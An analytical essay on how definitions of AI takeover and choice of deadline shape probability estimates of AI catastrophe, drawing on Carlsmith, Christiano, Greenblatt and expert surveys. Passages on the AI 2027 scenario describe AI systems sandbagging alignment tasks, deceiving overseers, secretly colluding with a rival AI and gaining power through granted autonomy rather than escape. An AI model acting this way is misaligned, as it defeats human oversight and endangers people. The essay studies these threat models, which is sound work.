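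Testers inside a company might detect that a system could defeat an army, if the system did not hide it. Outsiders would depend on what the company let them see. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that AI progress there was roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, arguing that it could help competitors. A company would probably be more secretive about a finding that its system could defeat an army than about the speed of its research.

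### One agent or many

Bostrom's endpoint requires a single winner, whereas permanent disempowerment does not. Hadshar notes that some scholars treat interactions among many agents as a separate route to existential risk. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a clear lead over its American rivals, but Lifland now considers a close race more likely. In a later AI Futures Project scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain.

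Lifland points out that Consensus-1 is technically one AI but might act as two, since it pursues a compromise between the goals of the American and Chinese systems. A definition that depends on the number of agents therefore needs a rule for counting merged systems.

The number of AI systems could also affect what happens to people. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland, described an argument by an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, that many AI systems with different goals would need something like property rights in order to trade. They might then respect human property too, because each system would expect more capable ones to come later and would not want them to rob it. Lifland replied that intelligence has limits, so eventually a system would have no stronger successor to fear. Filan thought that reaching those limits might take ages. If Assadi is right, a world of many AI systems could leave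 people with some power, which would strengthen the case for reserving the word "takeover" for a single winner.

Evidence about how AI systems from different companies behave when they meet would be useful. Rivalry might protect people if the systems exposed one another's misconduct, but the number of systems would matter less if they secretly cooperated against their operators. Lifland thinks three misaligned systems could probably cooperate, depending on how similar their goals were. People at the time could easily count the companies but might never learn of an agreement between the systems. In *AI 2027*, nobody discovers the one that Agent-5 makes with its Chinese rival in 2028.

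### Seizure or drift

Until 2030, the AI systems in *AI 2027* gain most of their authority with human permission. The committee grants Agent-5 more autonomy, generals let it into the armed forces, and governments set aside special economic zones for its factories. Lifland explains that a misaligned system might prefer this to escaping because, if it escaped, it would have few computer chips and might provoke people into uniting against it, whereas if it stayed, it could use the company's computers and eventually influence the government.

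From outside, these events look much like gradual disempowerment. The difference is that Agent-4 and Agent-5 deceive people on purpose. The committee deliberately grants Agent-5 autonomy, but it does not know Agent-5's goals, so the transfer does not meet Carlsmith's standard for an intended transfer.

To tell a seizure from drift, investigators would need evidence about the systems' aims. In the scenario, Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. This suggests that Agent-4 had been putting some of its ability into doing those tasks badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover, though the probes are known to give false alarms. Repeated findings of this kind would point to a seizure. If careful tests kept finding no such evidence and people still lost influence, drift would be the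 better description.

People alive at the time would recognise a violent seizure of power, but a quiet one might be visible only to a few employees, who might not be believed. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's researchers collect the right evidence in time, but the committee finds it inconclusive.

### Whether people can undo it

The definitions also differ on whether a takeover is complete while people could still reverse it. One measure of this is how much AI systems still depend on human work. If people mine the metals, repair the power lines and make the chips, they can stop an AI system by refusing to continue. In *AI 2027*, the special economic zones produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028, and an economy run entirely by such robots would double in about a year. If a growing share of mines, power stations and chip factories ran without people, that would be evidence that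 people's loss of power was becoming permanent.

A government could get better evidence from a rehearsal, such as switching off the AI systems in one ministry for a week to see whether the ministry still functioned. Success would show that people could recover that ministry, but not that they could recover everything at once from systems that resisted.

Loss of control over a single system is the easiest endpoint to observe, since its operator can try to shut it down. Even so, OpenAI did not realise until 20 July 2026 that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. Somebody has to try to correct society's course and fail before people can observe that society has lost the ability to do so. People can observe that they have lost power, but not that the loss is permanent.

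Even extinction may be reversible in the scenario. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival", and according to a footnote, arguably only a few people actually died. But the AI systems decide whether to revive anyone, so the possibility of revival gives people no power.

### Whose influence counts

The other ending of *AI 2027*, the "slowdown", leaves control of an obedient superintelligence with a committee of ten people. The 80,000 Hours video calls the result "some sort of oligarchy". In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo said that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their best one to three systems, about ten "minds" could decide almost everything. He added that whoever controlled all the AI systems would not need other people.

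His last point is partly testable. If rulers with obedient AI systems still had to bargain with workers, soldiers and taxpayers, most people would have kept some power, and it would make sense to watch only for takeovers by AI. If the rulers could ignore everyone else, their seizure of power would have much the same political effect on most people as a seizure by an AI system. But evidence cannot settle whether ten human rulers should count as "humanity", because that depends on what a definition is meant to protect.

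The ten would know they held power, but the public might not find out until much later. In the same interview, Kokotajlo complained that information about AI progress is concentrated inside the companies. He considered it unacceptable that the public might learn six months late that a company had fully automated its research.

A footnote in *AI 2027* uses C. S. Lewis's term "Conditioners" for people who can shape all later generations as they please. It applies the term to Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart in the race ending, and to the committee in the slowdown ending. Carlsmith's definition would count only the race ending as a takeover. A definition based on society's ability to correct course could count both, even though people survive in the slowdown ending and at least some remain in charge.

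## How the choice of endpoint changes probability estimates

People often express the danger from AI as a single percentage. Two people's percentages may differ because they disagree about AI or because they chose different endpoints. A few writers have given separate figures for several endpoints at the same time. The gaps between one writer's figures show how much the endpoint matters, because all of them reflect the same beliefs about AI.

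### Carlsmith's six credences

Carlsmith arrived at about 5 per cent by assigning a credence, or subjective probability, to each of his six premises. Each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying all six gives the probability that every premise is true. Multiplying only the earlier ones gives the probability of a less severe outcome.

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence if the earlier premises hold | Product so far |
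|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan and understand power, at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
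| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

On these numbers, damage of over $1 trillion is two and a half times as likely as permanent disempowerment. The gap of about 8 percentage points covers futures in which AI systems seek power and do enormous harm, but people keep or regain control. Moving the endpoint from disempowerment to existential catastrophe hardly changes the estimate, because Carlsmith is almost sure that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. A reader who thought AI rule had an even chance of turning out well could accept his 5.4 per cent estimate for disempowerment and still put existential catastrophe at 2.7 per cent.

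Each product is lower than the total probability Carlsmith would give that kind of outcome. The 13.5 per cent leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, however costly, because the premise requires AI systems to seek power. The 5.4 per cent leaves out cases in which people lose power to a dictator, or to AI systems that never sought it. Both figures also leave out anything after 2070. Carlsmith chose that year because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether he was right, but his main arguments do not depend on the date.

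Carlsmith calls his estimate "highly-unstable", and the multiplication helps to explain why. Few people can judge any of these premises to within ten percentage points, but adding ten points to each of the first five credences raises the final product from 5 to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8 per cent.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. His note gives only the new total, not the intermediate figures, so readers cannot tell whether his estimate for $1 trillion of damage also rose. If he changed only the fifth credence, from 40 to at least 78 per cent, the estimate for that damage would still be 13.5 per cent. If he changed only the first four, it would be at least 26 per cent.

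### Christiano's 22 and 46 per cent

Paul Christiano listed his estimates in 2023 because people kept asking him for the probability of "a really bad outcome" and he had several answers. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that could make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not take over, but smarter AI that they build does | 7% |
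| Any AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die within those ten years for other reasons | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way in that period | 15% |
| Humanity's future is irreversibly damaged within those ten years, in total | 46% |

The total of 46 per cent is the sum of 22 per cent for takeover, 9 per cent for deaths from other causes and 15 per cent for other irreversible damage. The last category includes a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, and people "driving ourselves crazy". More than half of the 46 per cent therefore involves no AI takeover. A journalist could accurately report that Christiano put the danger at 11, 20, 22 or 46 per cent, and readers would form very different impressions of him depending on which number they saw.

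Christiano defined an AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping humans. He did not require anyone to die, and he allowed that the result might not be terrible by an objective standard. His definition is similar to Carlsmith's permanent disempowerment, but it applies whether or not the AI systems gained power by seeking it.

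The time limits differ too. Most of Christiano's estimates refer to the ten years after people build powerful AI. He gave no limit for the 22 per cent, but later explained that almost all of it fell within the same ten years. Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, so converting Christiano's 22 per cent to the same deadline would also require a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive.

Christiano asked people to treat his figures as having "0.5 significant figures". He said he might answer 50 per cent one day and 33 or 66 per cent the next, usually without having learned anything new. So the difference between his 20 per cent for most humans dying and his 22 per cent for takeover means very little. The difference between 22 and 46 per cent is more informative, because he reached the larger figure by adding outcomes that the smaller one excludes.

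On the podcast *Bankless*, Christiano gave a chance of "something like" 10 to 20 per cent of "AI takeover, [with] many [or] most humans dead", as Futurism's *AI Caramba* reported. His list gives separate estimates of 22 per cent for a takeover and 11 per cent for one that kills most people within ten years. The podcast estimate could refer to either endpoint.

By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The statement gives no number, and its endpoint and deadline differ from those of 2023, so readers cannot use it to calculate how much his 22 per cent estimate has changed.

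### Deaths after a takeover

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power, and estimates how many people would then die. His guess, averaged over the possible outcomes, is about half of the people alive. He puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent.

These figures are conditional on a takeover. Multiplying Christiano's 22 per cent chance of takeover by Greenblatt's 25 per cent would give a 5.5 per cent chance of extinction through takeover, but this is only a rough illustration because they define takeover differently. Greenblatt, unlike Christiano, excludes cases in which AI systems gain power by trading with people and largely keep their side of the bargain.

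Industrial expansion contributes most to Greenblatt's estimate of the probability of extinction. AI systems that kept building factories might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, which would kill people as a by-product. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and mean giving up well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough for the systems to do so.

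Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that the systems would have at least this slight motivation, and a 20 per cent chance that something, such as fierce competition between AI systems, would stop it from being enough. The chance that slight motivation exists and is enough is therefore about 70 per cent. After allowing for stronger motives and for systems that do not want to expand quickly, he estimates a 15 per cent chance of extinction by this route.

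He adds smaller chances that AI systems would kill everyone to win or keep power, or because they actively wanted people dead, which brings his estimate of the chance of extinction to about 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The average share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

One commenter on the post accepted the structure of the argument but gave AI systems at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance of caring about people even a little. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 per cent with 15 would reduce his 70 per cent to 12. This disagreement is about AI itself, since both estimates concern the same event under the same assumption.

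Greenblatt's definitions of death and extinction also affect the figures. He counts extinction only if the takeover kills every human within 300 years. He counts a person as dead if an AI system changes them so much, without their informed consent, that they effectively become someone else. Copying a person's brain into a computer also counts as death unless the person agrees or would accept it on reflection, so most of the victims whose brains the robots scan in *AI 2027* would count as dead.

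Greenblatt's figure of one half resembles one that readers could get from Christiano's list by dividing 11 by 22. But Christiano estimated the probability that more than half of humanity dies, while Greenblatt estimated the average share of people who die. If a takeover were certain to kill exactly 40 per cent of humanity, the probability that most people die would be zero, but the average share would be 40 per cent. Christiano said the two were fairly close in his own case. His 11 per cent also covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI.

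### When two figures contradict each other

A simple rule from probability theory shows when such estimates conflict. If one outcome always involves another, it cannot be the more likely of the two:

P(extinction through takeover) ≤ P(takeover) ≤ P(irreversibly damaged future)

Extinction through takeover can't be more likely than takeover, and takeover can't be more likely than irreversible damage, provided that all three estimates use the same deadline and assumptions and that a takeover counts as irreversible damage. Under these conditions, someone who gives 5 per cent for extinction through takeover can agree completely with someone who gives 22 per cent for takeover. Someone who gives 30 per cent for extinction through takeover must disagree with that second person, because their own estimate for takeover has to be at least 30 per cent.

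Two forecasters can also disagree while giving the same figure. Suppose one gives 5 per cent for AI causing extinction by 2070, and the other gives 5 per cent for AI causing either extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time. The second figure also covers extinction after 2070 and permanent disempowerment that humans survive. Unless the second forecaster gives those outcomes no chance, they must put extinction by 2070 below 5 per cent, so they are less worried about it than the first.

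### What AI Impacts asked researchers

The best-known surveys use an endpoint that combines extinction and disempowerment. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round, a survey of 2,778 researchers. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

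*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard, reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered the original gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. These researchers could have imagined different futures. One might have considered only extinction, believing that any survivors would always recover power, while another pictured people living comfortably under AI rule forever. If both gave the outcome they had in mind a 5 per cent chance, the survey would record the same answer.

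The survey question sets no deadline and counts harm that AI causes by any route, including war and misuse. Carlsmith's argument covers much less, because it has a deadline of 2070 and requires AI systems to seek power. The median researcher's estimate and Carlsmith's original estimate are both 5 per cent, but the researcher would have to give a lower figure for Carlsmith's narrower event unless every other route seemed impossible.

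AI Impacts also asked researchers about the subject using different wordings. DailyAI quotes the group's announcement that four questions produced medians of 5 per cent or more, which the group called consistent. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction varied more, from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent depending on the question. A newspaper could therefore report either figure from the same survey.

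AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, the median answer to the general question was now 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. The mean across three versions of the question, answered by 1,489 people, was almost the same, at 18.2 per cent. This suggests that the wording had little effect on the average in that round.

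The median doubled between the surveys, while the mean rose by only about two points. A fairly small change in answers can double the median. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when the share answering at least 10 per cent passes one half. In the combined 2024 answers, that share was 51 per cent. If about thirty of those 1,489 people had answered 5 per cent instead of 10, the median would have been below 10. The rise in the mean suggests that researchers became somewhat more worried, but far less than twice as worried.

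Wording mattered far more in another pair of questions. Researchers in the 2024 survey gave a 50 per cent chance that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist by 2042. When they were asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. It is hard to see why any occupation would remain impossible to automate for 56 years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply. The paper reporting the survey does not fully explain the difference.

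This difference affects which calendar years Christiano's estimates cover. His ten years begin when AI makes human labour obsolete, and either of the survey's descriptions could describe that moment. The ten years would end in 2052 if counted from 2042, or in 2108 if counted from 2098. Most of his 22 per cent would fall before Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 in the first case and after it in the second.

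### Framing and samples

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how AI Impacts frames its questions about extinction. The criticism has some support from a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, described by Portfolio, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. People who would not have raised the subject themselves may still give an estimate when asked for one.

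The two results are compatible, because the open question measures what people think about most, while the AI Impacts question measures how likely they think a particular disaster is. A homeowner might think a house fire has a 5 per cent chance of happening and still worry more about the mortgage. To get a probability for a disaster, a survey has to mention it. The framing criticism would be stronger if researchers gave much lower figures when the questionnaire listed several good and bad outcomes together.

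Estimates also depend on who answers the survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents AI Impacts' 2024 results. The group sent 19,874 invitations to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies (about 10 per cent), and removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to fill in a long questionnaire on its future, or less willing if they found such questions pointless. AI Impacts also thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

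The Harvard audience gave a median of about 50 per cent before the event, ten times the figure from AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several probable reasons for the difference. People who attend an event about existential risk are unlikely to be typical. The audience also answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI had advanced considerably, and chose from ranges instead of writing their own number. Their question also added a bracketed remark about "unimpeded" development.

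Each of these could have raised the answers, and the comparison cannot show by how much. But Christiano's estimates suggest how much adding "unimpeded" might matter. He put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at 15 per cent with realistic efforts to prevent it, and at about 50 per cent with no such efforts. If "unimpeded" led the Harvard audience to imagine that nobody would intervene, they were estimating the risk in a much more dangerous future than the researchers were.

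Public interviews with company insiders are still less representative. In September 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of the largest AI laboratories, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at no less than 10 per cent, a figure he found absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show what some knowledgeable people believe, but they would be a poor basis for estimating the average view inside the companies.

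### Much lower thresholds

Some recent surveys ask about harm far short of a takeover, and their probabilities are correspondingly higher. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median estimates of 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters.

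This threshold is lower than it first appears because either deaths or cost alone is enough. A failure that crashed one large passenger aircraft could kill enough people to meet it, even if it cost far less than $100 billion. The result is very weak evidence about the probability that people will lose power, since people have remained in charge through thousands of disasters of this size. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier tournament by the same institute put human extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent. Different forecasters and dates explain part of the gap between 62 and 3 per cent, but a large gap was to be expected because the endpoints differ so much in severity.

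*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a threshold in the middle. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, who rated 24 kinds of risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level by 2030.

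These 18 figures alone do not determine the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030. If each risk had a chance of exactly 10 per cent, that probability would be about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, and 10 per cent if they always occurred together. The categories overlap, since a cyberattack could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability, so 85 per cent is probably too high for risks of that size.

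The experts also rated the risks on the assumption that governments and organisations would take cost-effective precautions. Only five of the 24 risks then stayed above 10 per cent, although all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. A report that quoted either the 18 or the five without mentioning this assumption could misrepresent the study.

### How a deadline can slip

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade". He later added that the risk from existing models was low. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) repeats his deadline correctly, but the summary above it says that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade".

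The next decade runs to September 2036, ten years after Hubinger wrote, while the current decade ends in 2030, about four years after. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years means about 4 per cent by the end of 2030, and a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2030 means about 22 per cent over ten years. Changing "the next decade" to "the end of the decade" therefore more than doubles the implied yearly risk. Jacob Coxon's warning, which did refer to the end of the decade, appears in the same article and may have caused the confusion.

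The word "could" creates another ambiguity. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* describes Hubinger's estimate as a "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans". Read literally, this is the probability that AI will have the ability to kill everyone, an endpoint close to Bostrom's. The Los Angeles Times reports it as the probability of extinction, which requires AI to use that ability and succeed. The probability that AI will be able to kill everyone must be at least as high as the probability that it will do so, and might be several times higher.

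Sceptics' and pessimists' estimates can move closer together when the deadline is longer. A sceptic might expect a constant 0.02 per cent chance of an AI takeover each year, which gives about 1.5 per cent over 74 years and 18 per cent over a thousand years. A worried forecaster might give 20 per cent for the first 74 years but believe that the danger will be over if humanity survives them. Their estimates differ by a factor of thirteen over 74 years but are almost the same over a thousand. They disagree mainly about when AI will become dangerous and whether people can make it permanently safe. A survey limited to this century would show that they disagree but not why.

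### What a delay does to the estimate

The endpoint also changes probabilities by changing the date on which an event counts as complete. In the following invented example, humanity has a 2 per cent chance each year of passing the point of no return, and a takeover always follows after a fixed delay. The chance that humanity has passed the point within D years is:

1 − 0.98ᴰ

If the takeover is complete L years later, only a point of no return in the first D − L years can produce a completed takeover by the deadline. The chance of completion is therefore:

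1 − 0.98⁽ᴰ ⁻ ᴸ⁾ if D is greater than L, and zero otherwise

| Deadline | Point of no return passed | Takeover complete, 10-year delay | Takeover complete, 40-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 37% | 23% | 0% |
| 50 years | 64% | 55% | 18% |
| 100 years | 87% | 84% | 70% |

All the figures in a row are for the same future. With a deadline of 23 years, a forecaster who counts the point of no return gives a probability of 37 per cent, while one who counts a completed takeover may give 23 per cent or zero, depending on how long completion takes after that point. An audience could easily conclude that one of the forecasters is complacent. If the delay were forty years, as long as the interval between Cajamarca and the fall of Vilcabamba, the estimate of zero would be correct but very misleading, because there would be a 37 per cent chance that by the deadline people could no longer prevent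 the takeover.

The effect shrinks as the deadline moves further away. A ten-year delay lowers the estimate by 14 percentage points when the deadline is 23 years away, but by only 3 when it is a century away. The effect is also small when the delay is short. In *AI 2027*, about two and a half years pass between the point of no return and the death of most people, and a delay that long would lower the example's estimate only from 37 to 34 per cent. People who expect events to move that fast have less reason to argue about endpoints than those who expect a gradual loss of power over several decades.

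Nobody knows in advance how long the delay between the point of no return and a complete takeover would be, and using the average delay can give the wrong probability. If the delay is equally likely to be zero or forty years, the immediate takeovers alone give a probability of about 19 per cent over 23 years. A forecaster who assumed the average delay of twenty years would allow only three years for the point of no return and get 6 per cent. Forecasters can avoid this error by calculating the probability for each possible delay and then combining the results.

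The example also assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and that passing the point of no return always leads to a takeover. The yearly chance would probably change as AI improved, perhaps rising sharply when powerful AI arrived and falling later. People could also avoid a takeover by luck after passing the point of no return. If a takeover followed in only 80 per cent of cases, the 23 per cent in the table would fall to about 18 per cent.

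### Reading a quoted probability

A probability estimate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the endpoint, the deadline, the conditions its author assumed, and which causes count.

| Estimate | Endpoint | Deadline | Conditions and causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 5.4% | Permanent disempowerment | 2070 | AI systems seek power in unintended ways |
| Christiano, 22% | AI systems govern the world | Mostly within ten years of powerful AI | People make realistic efforts to prevent it |
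| Greenblatt, 25% | Extinction | 300 years after a takeover | Misaligned AI has already taken over |
| AI Impacts survey of 2024, median 10% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Any advance in AI |
| Hubinger, more than 10% | Extinction | September 2036 | AI kills everyone |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, median 62% | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | End of 2050 | A single event caused by AI |

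The cause can be hard to settle even when an author specifies everything else. Christiano's 9 per cent estimate for deaths without a takeover includes deaths from war and terrorism during a period of rapid change that AI brings about. If a government killed most people with a new weapon five years after powerful AI arrived, and human scientists had designed the weapon with AI's help, one reader might blame AI and another the government. Christiano would not say that people had died "from AI" if AI only sped up the change and something else then killed them.

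Nanda's figure of at least 10 per cent, as SMARTmania reports it, has a clear endpoint but no deadline. It could describe a danger more urgent than Hubinger's or one spread over centuries. A government deciding what to do next year would need to know which, so a date from Nanda would be more useful to it than a more precise percentage.
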